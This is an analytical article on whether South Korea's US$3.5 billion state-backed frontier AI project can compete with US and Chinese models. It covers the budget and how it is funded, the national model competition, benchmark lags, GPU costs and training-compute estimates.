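# Can US$3.5 billion make Korea's state-backed AI model competitive with US and Chinese frontier AI?

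## What the Korean government has promised

South Korea's frontier AI project is a state programme to build a Korean AI model close to the best in the world. The government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won in it, about US$3.5 billion, and to start development in March 2027. (Dollar amounts here assume 1,340 won to the dollar.) The Ministry of Science and ICT is in charge. South Korea's parliament approved the money on 2 December 2026, but who will spend it, and through what kind of company, has not been decided.

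A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, so the standard rises as models improve. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can download and run it. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips used to train and run models. In a training run, thousands of GPUs spend weeks or months adjusting the parameters to fit a very large body of data. Developers measure that data in tokens, units of text that are often shorter than a word.

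### How 3.5 trillion won became 4.7 trillion

Korean officials date the idea to April 2026, when the US company Anthropic previewed its model Claude Mythos. According to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026), government and industry both concluded that the global competition had entered a different phase. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, later told the Assembly that his ministry had then prepared the project in time for the May budget request (이, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 기업 몰아주기 우려에 사업 구조 변경*).

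Bae gave the first public cost estimate on 20 July, at a press conference marking his first year in office. He said that a frontier model would take about 3.5 trillion won or more, and that he was still negotiating with the budget authorities (헤럴드경제 미주판, *배경훈 부총리, “프론티어 AI 추진, 3조5000억원 대규모 투자 필요*, 2026). His estimate, about US$2.6 billion, is easy to confuse with the later headline figure of US$3.5 billion.

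Six weeks later, the plan had grown by a third. On 1 September, the cabinet approved the ministry's 2027 budget proposal, which had separate lines for chips, data and talent. According to The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026), officials made the total public on 8 September, giving a figure of 4.7 trillion won for a model on a par with the global frontier, and said they had not yet settled the details.

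Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister responsible for AI, gave the fullest explanation at a briefing on 2 October, which the Korean press reported on 5 October. Asked why the project needed 4.7 trillion won, he said that teams given around 1,000 GPUs each could not keep up with frontier models and that investment had to be of a different order of magnitude (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*). His goal was to come close to China's top open models, and he called matching the richest US companies unrealistic.

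His argument explains why the old sum was too small, but not why the new one is large enough. Ryu said that the ministry had consulted companies and experts, and that they agreed on concentrating resources instead of spreading them. But some of those companies could receive the money, so their agreement is weak evidence about the amount. The government has not published the papers that might explain the figure. At the Assembly's audit of the ministry on 23 October, the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha asked for the draft budget that the ministry had submitted on 29 May. Bae replied that the budget authorities objected to handing it over, but that lawmakers could come and read it, according to *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정* (서, 2026).

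### What is in the budget

Three budget lines in the September proposal belong to the project. The won figures below come from *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026).

| Item | Won | US dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 GPUs of the Vera Rubin class | 3.85 trillion | 2.87 billion | 82% |
| About 1 trillion tokens of high-quality data | 800 billion | 600 million | 17% |
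| Programme for generative-AI talent | 25 billion | 19 million | 0.5% |
| Total | 4.675 trillion | 3.49 billion | |

Vera Rubin is the next generation of AI hardware from the US chipmaker Nvidia. The word "class" leaves the ministry some room over the exact product. The money is mainly for chips, with a large amount for data and far less for people. It is budgeted for a single year, and neither Bae nor Ryu named a sum for 2028 or later when they explained the project in October.

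The total of 4.675 trillion won also largely explains why press reports differ. Reports from September and October give 4.7 trillion won. Reports of the final budget, such as *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입* (박, 2026) and *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조원...AI･첨단과학기술 본격 투자* (연, 2026), give 4.6 trillion for GPUs, data and talent. The total becomes 4.7 when rounded to one decimal place and 4.6 when truncated. Neither article mentions a cut, and the ministry's overall AI budget passed the Assembly at the size proposed in September, according to *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요* (김, 2026).

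The same reports, however, round another item in the September proposal up from 795.6 billion won to 0.8 trillion. If the 4.6 trillion figure is also rounded to the nearest 0.1 trillion, the Assembly must have cut the project by between 25 and 125 billion won. Even the largest cut in that range would be less than 3% of the total, so 4.7 trillion remains a fair figure for the state's contribution.

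A much larger number often appears beside it. The ministry's whole AI budget for 2027 is 9.4 trillion won (about $7 billion), 84% more than in 2026, and the frontier project accounts for half of it. The rest goes to things that will not train a frontier model, or will do so only indirectly:

- 1.86 trillion won for AI services, including a free chatbot and AI agents for the general public
- 1.17 trillion won under the heading of an inclusive AI society, for example for AI-centred universities
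- 0.8 trillion won for data-centre technology, AI for robots and machinery, and Korean AI chips
- about 0.9 trillion won that shares a budget heading with the frontier project, which makes that heading 5.6 trillion won in all

Comparing the 9.4 trillion won, or even the 5.6 trillion, with what a foreign laboratory spends on its models overstates the Korean effort.

### A fund filled by the chip boom

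The money comes from the Future Response Fund, a new state fund that starts in 2027. Korea's semiconductor industry is booming, and tax receipts have run well ahead of plan. The fund will collect this extra revenue, save some of it for bad years and invest the rest in long-term priorities. One of its five accounts, the growth account, covers AI and other strategic technologies, and the government may use it to make grants, offer loans and buy shares (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*).

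In the budget proposal of 1 September, the government expected the fund to take in 162.3 trillion won in 2027 and spend 45.4 trillion on AI and advanced industry, young people, the regions and talent, according to 김 (2026) in *AI·청년·지방·인재에 45.4조…'미래대응기금' 주요 사업은*. The frontier AI project comes to about a tenth of that spending. 임 (2026) reported in *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려* that the fund's final size is 201.5 trillion won, or $150 billion.

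The fund was the contested part. In *미래대응기금 두고 여야 충돌…“재정 안정화 저수지” vs “편법 저수지*, 신 (2026) reports that the governing Democratic Party described it as a reservoir that would steady public finances, while the opposition People Power Party saw it as a way for the government to spend beyond the Assembly's control. The Assembly's finance committee shared part of that worry in a review, which cited revenue that swings with the chip market, wide discretion for the government and weak control by parliament, according to 권 (2026) in *미래대응기금 세수 변동성 취약… 국회 재정통제성도 약화 가능성*.

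The parties then agreed on changes. The final law gives the government less freedom to change the fund's spending plan on its own and lets it use spare money to pay down government bonds, according to *미래대응기금법 국회 본회의 통과...자체 변경 범위 축소·국채 상환 근거 마련* (송, 2026). The law passed on 2 December by 158 votes to 95, with 9 abstentions (이데일리, *미래대응기금 설치법, 본회의 통과…찬성 158인*, 2026).

The 2027 money looks secure, but later funding depends on chip profits that nobody can guarantee. 임 already points to 2029 as a year when the extra revenue might run out and leave the state borrowing. A shortfall could matter more for AI than for a factory or a bridge, because a frontier model goes out of date quickly and a laboratory that wants to stay near the front has to keep spending.

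### From grants to shares

Until now the state has supported Korean model developers with grants, mostly as GPU access. The ministry first planned to continue this way. Bae told the Assembly on 23 October that it had intended to give the frontier work to the two winners of an older competition, the national foundation model project. That project gives each company about 1,000 GPUs. The new one would give 10,000 or more, and Bae feared the state would be accused of favouring particular firms. After talks with the budget authorities, the ministry decided to hold a separate open call, and the state will take an equity stake in the business in return for its money.

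Ryu also argued that shares allow the public to benefit if the project makes money. Taking equity requires a financial review by the state-owned Korea Development Bank, which Ryu warned takes considerable time. It also requires participants to match the state's money with private money, possibly inside a special purpose company set up for this project alone. The ministry has not decided whether to use such a company.

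### The older competition continues

The national foundation model project, which Koreans call Dokpamo for short, began in 2025. The government lends GPUs and data to rival teams, assesses them at intervals and drops some each time, so that the remaining teams get more. The project originally aimed for 95% of the performance of leading global models.

Five teams started, and four stood for the second assessment in August 2026, which left three. The ministry awarded up to 40 points for benchmark tests, 35 for expert ratings and 25 for user ratings. It eliminated Motif Technologies, a small research company, praising its technology but rating its model lower on usability. Only 4 points separated first from last on the benchmarks, and no team led in every category. These details come from 안 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*.

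Three teams remain, led by LG AI Research (the LG group's AI laboratory), the telecoms operator SK Telecom and the startup Upstage. Each has about 1,000 GPUs for the current stage. The ministry estimates that renting that many for six months would cost roughly 40 billion won per team, or 120 billion won ($90 million) for all three. That is under 3% of what the government now wants to put into the frontier project.

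The third stage runs until the end of January 2027, and the ministry plans to pick two finalists in mid-February. Nam says the choice will come by the end of 2026, but several other accounts of the ministry's plans give the February date. "We will select two. That is certain," Ryu said at his October briefing, as quoted in *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI* (Jie, 2026).

The prize for the two finalists is less certain. The government originally promised them 1,000 GPUs each through 2027. Nam reports that this promise stands, and that the finalists may choose between joining the frontier project and adapting their own models for particular industries. In the transcript by 안, however, Ryu says he is still considering whether to support them in the same way as before.

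Finalists will not enter the frontier project automatically. They may get some preference, but Ryu wants other companies, including startups, to have a fair chance. The call will be open to single firms, consortia and special purpose companies, according to a Reuters report of 6 October relayed by 凤凰网's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026).

### A short calendar

Ryu aimed to publish the call for applicants as soon as the Assembly approved the budget, choose the developer as early as February and begin soon afterwards. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, gives March 2027 as the start date. The Assembly has approved the budget, but the press coverage of 3 December mentions no call, and there is no sign that the ministry has issued one since.

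The new call should open in December, but the ministry wants to take into account the results of the older contest, which ends only in February. One of that contest's expert judges told 이 that participants were bound to find this confusing. The ministry has less than three months to publish its criteria, judge the bids, get them through the bank's review and decide who owns what. In late October Bae was still discussing what form the investment should take.

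## What counts as competitive, and how far Korean models are from it

The ministry has said how much the frontier AI project will cost but not how good the model must be. Ryu has come closest to defining a target. He aims for a model close behind China's top open models. According to 안's transcript, he thought this was possible if the state invested about 5 trillion won and private investors added a corresponding amount.

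Ryu's forecast depends on "corresponding" private investment in addition to the state's 4.7 trillion won. He did not define "corresponding", but if private investors have to match the state won for won, his forecast applies to a project of about 10 trillion won ($7.5 billion).

The older national foundation model project does have a numerical target of 95%, measured against global models from the previous six months. Ryu called 95% of a frontier model a vague standard, 이 reports, and said the ministry was discussing a concrete goal with experts. He wanted a goal the public would accept as worth the money, but did not yet have one in October.

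Bae describes the project in grander terms. In July he predicted that states would control frontier models almost like nuclear weapons, and asked whether Koreans could keep using foreign AI services if they suddenly stopped or cost 20 or 100 times as much (서 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "독자 AI 확보 못하면 글로벌 기업에 종속...피지컬AI 3년 내 성과*). In September he wrote that the gap between countries with and without frontier AI could become far wider (Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). A social media post on 6 October went further, saying Korea should become able to drive AI development with an eye to superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. By 23 October he was calling frontier AI a national strategic asset that Korea had to secure (이 (2026), in *종일 프런티어AI 공방…배경훈 "국가적인 전략자산 차원, 반드시 확보*).

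The two men's goals would need different budgets, although the men do not contradict each other outright. A model close behind the best Chinese ones is a goal for a fast follower, whereas a country that wants to help lead the way to superintelligence has to compete with the US companies that Ryu thinks Korea cannot match.

### Which of these claims can be tested

Ryu's goal will be testable once the ministry specifies the Chinese model, the test, the date and the shortfall it will accept. Bae has set a nearer deadline for the older project. He told the Assembly on 6 October that its third stage, which ends in January, should produce models close to the open models used around the world (서 and 안, 2026, *'AI 대장동' 우려에…배경훈 부총리 "독파모 성과 내고 있다*). Anyone will be able to check this within weeks of their release. Bae also said that the second stage had secured Korea's position as the world's third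 AI power. That may well be true, but Korea could still be far behind the country in second place.

The loss of access he warned about has already happened once. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Korea Internet & Security Agency and several Korean chip and telecoms companies lost access to them overnight. The controls lasted 18 days (김, 2026, *AI 주권, 흩어진 GPU로는 지킬 수 없다*).

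The episode shows that an ally can lose access to the best closed models. It is a weaker argument for building a Korean model at the level of China's open-weight ones, because Korean industry already uses those, as Bae himself has said, and nobody can switch off a model that a company has downloaded. A Korean model would give users an alternative if Chinese developers stop publishing their weights, or if they do not trust a Chinese model.

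The security argument can also be tested, because several groups measure how well models attack computer systems. On 23 October, Bae said that defending against AI-driven hacking might require a frontier model as well as a specialised security model (이 (2026), in *배경훈 "프런티어 모델 개발 필요성도 있다"…AI 해킹 대응·부처 협력 강화*). He had already conceded that the frontier model would take time, so the security model had to come first. The security model was due in July 2027, and he promised to bring that date forward in steps (안 and 서 (2026), in *"AI 해킹 관련 센터 운영 예산 반영 안돼*).

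No test available in 2027 or 2028 will show whether Korea can lead the way towards superintelligence, so that aim is not a useful standard for judging the 4.7 trillion won.

### Scores on a common index

The usual measure is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. The version in use in August 2026 combined results from nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule, into one number. The benchmarks covered professional work, banking tasks, coding, difficult science questions, long documents and factual accuracy.

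The ministry commissioned Artificial Analysis to test the four Korean models then still in the older competition. The Korean figures below come from a 13 August report on the results. The Chinese and US figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs K-EXAONE* and a 17 August post by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026).

| Model | Developer | Score, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | 60 |
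| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI, US | 52 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Alibaba, China | 52 |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies, Korea | 47 |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage, Korea | 37 |
| A.X-K2 | SK Telecom, Korea | 35 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research, Korea | 31 |

The three Korean teams still in the competition scored 23 to 29 points below Kimi K3. Perhaps more worrying, LG's model, with 750 billion parameters, and SK Telecom's, with 692 billion, both lost easily to Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion and is small by current standards. The Korean teams' problem is clearly not just size. LG's description of its model, *K-EXAONE 2.0*, gives "frontier-level intelligence" as the aim, but the model's score is about half of Kimi K3's.

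Artificial Analysis has since replaced most of the tests with harder ones, and A.X-K2 looks worse on the new version. It scores 9 points, against a median of 23 for large open-weight models (Artificial Analysis, *A.X-K2*). In October the leaders on that version were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 55. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all had 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

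SK Telecom's model scores lower on the new version of the index than it did in August because the tests are harder, not because the model got worse. This is the main way an index can mislead. In January 2026, LG's first K-EXAONE scored 32, which put it seventh in the world among open-weight models, according to The Korea Times (2026). By August the same model scored 22, and Artificial Analysis' *K-EXAONE* now gives an estimate of 14. LG's successor model scored 31 on the August version, 9 points more than the first K-EXAONE. Comparing that 31 with the older model's 32 from January would wrongly suggest that LG had made no progress in seven months.

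The same problem undermines the 95% target. A.X-K2 had 58% of the best Chinese score in August and has 16% on the newer version. Ryu was right to want something else, because scoring 58% as high as another model doesn't necessarily make a model 58% as capable, and whoever chooses the tests largely decides the percentage.

### What the second-stage evaluation rewarded

The index accounted for only a quarter of the marks in the ministry's August evaluation. The details below come from 서 (2026), *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*.

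| Part | Maximum | Best score | Average of four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 11.9 (Motif) | 9.48 |
| Korean state benchmark | 15 | 13.4 (SK Telecom) | 13.05 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 29.5 (LG) | 28.75 |
| 49 heads of AI startups | 15 | 11.6 (SK Telecom) | 10.53 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.6 (LG) | 7.03 |

The National Information Society Agency, a state body, ran the Korean benchmark, which covered mathematics, knowledge, long texts, safety, reliability, Korean and instruction-following. The four teams averaged 87% on it and 38% on the international index. Tests on which everyone does well are little help in judging who is closest to the frontier, though they may be useful for other purposes.

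The experts' 35 points covered more than the models themselves. Ten were for strategy and technology, 10 for results and plans, and 15 for the team's likely contribution to the wider economy and society. The experts also checked that each model met a minimum standard of independent development.

Motif led the international index by 10 points but was eliminated over usability, which Ryu said carried considerable weight (정 (2026), in *독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다*). The ministry in effect divided the index score by four, which reduced Motif's 16-point lead over LG to 4 points out of 100. The ratings could outweigh that lead, since the gap between the best and worst teams was 5 points in the user ratings and 2.4 in the expert ratings, according to 안 (2026), in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"*.

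By the same conversion, Kimi K3, the best open model of the summer, would have earned 15 of the 25 points, only about 7 more than LG, whose model ranked far lower. That gap would have been worth less than the 10 points for public opinion.

There is a case for this design. A high score can come from tuning a model to the tests, and an industry source quoted in the August report warned that such a model may disappoint in real use. The older project also aims to spread AI through Korean industry and government, where a pleasant, reliable model may be more useful than a highly capable one. But the ministry plans to consider the competition's final results when choosing the developer of the frontier model. If it judges the third stage the same way, it will be using scores that measure rather little of the ability it wants to buy. Bae himself said in August that the evaluation system was "lagging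 behind global standards", according to Nam.

### Turning a score into months

A gap measured in time is easier to grasp than one measured in points, and it suits a project that aims to catch up. The most recent calculation is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). He used a different Artificial Analysis product, the Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

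His method measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which was 31 points below the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, at 368. The first closed model to reach 337 was Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days, or about three months, behind.

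The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level on 9 June, 177 days earlier. Ergo is 14 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro, but its lag is almost three months longer. Closed models appear a few times a year and the top score rises in jumps, so a difference of a few points can add months to the lag or leave it unchanged.

Raschka's comparison includes no Korean model, and nobody can convert Korean scores on the Intelligence Index into months by dividing them by an average rate of progress, because the two scales differ. But the example shows what Ryu's goal means. A Korean model that equalled Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December would have been three months behind the best public US model. It would also have missed the old target, since 337 is 92% of 368.

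Other calculations give somewhat longer lags. On the research group Epoch AI's general index, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten months where they are private. The longer figure is probably fairer, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. A Korean team under pressure to meet a government target would have a strong incentive to do well on the public questions.

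Measured lag also excludes unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer.

Trend lines deserve even more suspicion. In June 2026, Jamie Dborin of the AI company Doubleword extrapolated the shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He did not believe this projection, and when he repeated the exercise for 18 measures, the average lag had stayed just under five months throughout (Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*). The lag on 3 December was 93 days by Raschka's count.

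### Particular tasks

A single score hides large differences between kinds of work. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, China's best open model, scored 65.7 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding through a computer's command line, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4. That test alone would suggest that Kimi had caught up.

The result is different for cybersecurity, the task Bae stresses most. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

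The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the gap at four to seven months in July and thinks it has broadly held since. AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to attack. On three of them, it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, and neither model completed the hardest range (AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026)).

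Mythos 5 is one of the two models that Korean organisations lost access to for 18 days. A Korean model as good as China's best would by now roughly replace, for this purpose, what the US government withheld in June. But it would not match an attacker using the newest closed model, and half a year is a long time for defenders to be behind. If Bae means his security argument literally, he needs a better model than the one Ryu thinks Korea can build.

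Results on single tasks are most likely to mislead when the developer picks them. LG's first K-EXAONE ranked first on 10 of the 13 benchmarks in the first stage of the Korean competition, with an average of 72 points. It scored 32 on the Intelligence Index in the same month.

### The target moves while Korea builds

All of these figures go out of date quickly. In October, Artificial Analysis expected the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights to cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3, as 佘 reports. Moonshot released them on 4 November. By 4 December, newer US models were out and Kimi K3.1 Pro, though unchanged, was again about 11 to 12 points behind, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

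Epoch AI's general index shows the same speed. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*), and its successor, Fable 5.2, had set a record of 174 by 11 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*). That gain of 8 points in about ten weeks is as large as the average gap between open and closed models this year.

Korea's developer is due to start in March 2027, but no official has given a release date. If the work takes a year and the model then matches Kimi K3.1 Pro's current score, it would be 18 months behind the closed frontier on 1 March 2028 by Raschka's method, because Fable 5.1 reached that score in September 2026. Few people would call the model competitive, even though it would have met a target written in December 2026.

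The experts advising the ministry would therefore do better to set a maximum lag, say three months behind the best Chinese open-weight model on the day of release, and to have outsiders measure it on questions the developer has never seen. A fixed score or a comparison with a Chinese model that already exists is the wrong kind of goal.

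## What 4.7 trillion won buys in chips and data

The 3.85 trillion won budgeted for 10,000 GPUs works out to 385 million won, or about $287,000, per GPU. In 2025 the ministry paid about 1.5 trillion won for 13,000 GPUs, or 115 million won each, according to *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급* (최, 2026). The new chips are much faster, but speed does not explain the whole difference.

The fullest account of the purchase is Money Today's *Next-generation chip 'Rubin' keeps getting more expensive* (2026), based on a ministry document that the lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon obtained. The ministry wants 140 racks of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 at 27.5 billion won ($20.5 million) each. A rack is a cabinet of linked computers, and each of these holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 ordinary processors, which makes 10,080 GPUs in all. (The article's English version says 18,000, apparently a translation error.)

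The number seems to come from Bae, who said in June that a model at the level of Claude Mythos would need about 10,000 Rubin GPUs. The ministry has not published the calculation behind his estimate.

### More than twice the analysts' price

The investment banks Bernstein and Morgan Stanley estimate that a rack costs less than half of what the ministry has budgeted for one. Money Today (2026) reported in August that Wells Fargo had estimated the cost of the components alone. *Japan's first national AI factory will use 27,500 GPUs* (TechSpot, 2026) cites a lower range from the industry.

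| Source of figure | Per rack | Per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Korean budget | $20.5 million | $285,000 |
| Bernstein | $9.1 million | $126,000 |
| Wells Fargo, components only | $8.3 million | $116,000 |
| Morgan Stanley | $7.8 million | $108,000 |
| Industry range | $5–7 million | $69,000–97,000 |

The government said it had allowed for infrastructure and for price rises caused by the GPU shortage. At Bernstein's price, 140 racks would cost 1.7 trillion won. That leaves 2.1 trillion won ($1.6 billion) for storage, cooling, installation, a reserve and the network between the racks. If prices do not rise much, the same money could buy a considerably larger cluster.

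Price rises are a risk, though. Memory accounts for about $2 million of Morgan Stanley's estimate for a rack, over five times as much as in the previous generation, according to PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148*. Samsung and SK hynix sell much of that memory, so the boom that finances Korea's new fund also raises the price of the fund's largest AI purchase.

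The budget looks less odd next to an earlier Korean contract. In June 2026 the ministry chose Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group for a 2.08 trillion won project to install 2,016 Vera Rubin GPUs and 7,688 of Nvidia's older B300s, according to Digital Today. Naver Cloud disclosed a value of 245.7 billion won for the 1,576 GPUs it may use for its own business (The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Secures Rights to Use 1,576 GPUs in Government Project*). The GPUs set aside for the companies' own use are all B300s, so that is about 156 million won per B300. If the other B300s cost the same, about 440 million won remains for each Vera Rubin. This estimate is rough because the disclosed value may differ from the purchase price, but 385 million won per GPU seems close to what the state already pays for an installed Vera Rubin.

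Nobody has said who will pay to run the GPUs. *정부, GPU 확보전 내년 '베라 루빈' 1만장 올인* (최, 2026) described what looks like the same purchase in July, although the ministry then also wanted the GPUs for public AI services. Under that plan, cloud companies would buy, install and operate them with state money. Under the 2026 contract, Naver Cloud houses and runs its share until 2031 and receives 1,576 of 4,120 GPUs in return. Together, the three contractors use about a third of the GPUs for their own cloud services. A frontier project on the same terms would leave its developer with roughly 6,600 of the 10,080 GPUs.

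Paying the bills in cash would be cheaper. *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, a guide from the investment firm Wing VC, puts the running costs of an NVL72 rack at $240,000 to $410,000 a year. For 140 racks that is $34 million to $57 million a year, and perhaps more for Vera Rubin, which needs more power than earlier racks. Five years at these rates would use less than a fifth of the $1.6 billion left over at Bernstein's price.

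Buying also compares well with renting. For the older competition, the ministry estimated that 1,000 GPUs would cost 40 billion won for six months, or 80 million won per GPU per year. At that rate, 3.85 trillion won would rent about 48,000 GPUs for one year. Suppose those are Blackwells, Nvidia's previous generation, and one Rubin GPU can replace four of them in training, as Nvidia projects for large models. Then 10,080 Rubins would do the work of about 40,000 Blackwells, and the purchase would pay for itself in a little over 14 months of full use.

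### What counts as one GPU

The word "GPU" is ambiguous for Nvidia's Rubin chips. valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2* explains that each Rubin GPU is a package containing two large pieces of silicon, called dies. Nvidia mounts two packages and one ordinary processor on a board called a superchip. Counting dies or boards instead of packages therefore gives a very different estimate of the cluster size the same money buys.

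| If "10,000 GPUs" means | Rubin packages | Racks | Price per rack | Training capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dies | 5,000 | 69 | $41 million | Half |
| Packages | 10,000 | 139 | $21 million | As planned |
| Two-GPU boards | 20,000 | 278 | $10 million | Double |

The ministry must mean packages rather than boards, because its document specifies 140 racks and Nvidia counts 72 GPUs in each. On price alone, boards would seem more likely, since $10 million a rack is close to Bernstein's estimate.

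### How much training the cluster can do

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. The formula is simple:

training compute = number of GPUs × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

A chip's peak speed depends on precision, the number of bits it uses to store each number. Fewer bits make the arithmetic faster but less exact, and with too few bits a model can fail to learn properly. Nvidia lists the training speed of one Rubin GPU as 4 petaflops (4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 with 8-bit numbers and 35 with its own 4-bit format. Nvidia also advertises 50 petaflops, but that figure is for running models, not training them.

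No cluster gets near its peak, because chips wait for data and for each other, and some break down. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its largest Llama 3 model, gives 38% to 43% of peak with 16-bit numbers. The share tends to be lower with 8-bit numbers, since the faster a chip calculates, the more time it spends waiting. From the chip hours and model size in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), one can work out that DeepSeek achieved about 17% of its chips' 8-bit peak. A figure of 25% for the Korean cluster assumes somewhat better software and the faster links inside Nvidia's new racks. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so the middle case is:

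10,080 × (17.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.25 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

| Case | Precision | Share of peak | Compute in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16-bit | 40% | 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Middle | 8-bit | 25% | 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| High | 4-bit | 30% | 9.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The high case is optimistic for a new team. Training a very large model in 4-bit arithmetic is difficult, and Nvidia still describes its speeds as preliminary.

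### What size of model that allows

A second rule relates training compute to the number of parameters in a model and the number of tokens it is trained on. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimated training compute at about 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the model performs two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

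The rule applies directly to a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Most large open-weight models are now mixtures of experts, which contain many specialised parts and use only a few for each token. For these, only the active parameters count.

Developers can spend compute on a bigger model or on more training data. Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that about 20 tokens per parameter gave the best result for a dense model. At that ratio, the compute in the middle case is enough to train a dense model of 1.8 trillion parameters on 36 trillion tokens. The low case gives 1.1 trillion parameters and 22 trillion tokens, and the high case gives 2.8 trillion parameters and 55 trillion tokens.

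A Korean developer would almost certainly build a mixture of experts instead, because it costs less to run. Nvidia's example of a frontier training job is a mixture of experts with 10 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens. Nvidia does not say how many parameters are active, but if the share is 3% to 5.5%, as in well-known Chinese models of 2024 and 2025, the job takes 1.8 to 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The Korean cluster could finish it in about 50 to 90 days in the middle case.

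### Set beside real models

Leading developers rarely publish their training compute, so the best-documented models are now rather old. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 below are Epoch AI's estimates, and the Llama figure is Meta's own. The two Chinese figures are approximated as 6 × active parameters × training tokens, using counts the developers published. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and Kimi K2 has 32 billion and was trained on 15.5 trillion.

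| Model | Developer and year | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI, US, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Korean cluster, middle case | 100-day run | 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, US, 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, US, 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, China, 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI, China, 2025 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The cluster could repeat the main training run of Kimi K2 in less than a day. Moonshot has surely used much more compute for its newer models, and the rule leaves out the reinforcement learning after the main run, in which the model practises tasks and a program rewards good results. Even so, the low case would provide enough compute for a model that needs over 40 times as much as Kimi K2. The 10,080 GPUs look like enough for the final training run of a model close behind China's best open ones, which is Ryu's goal.

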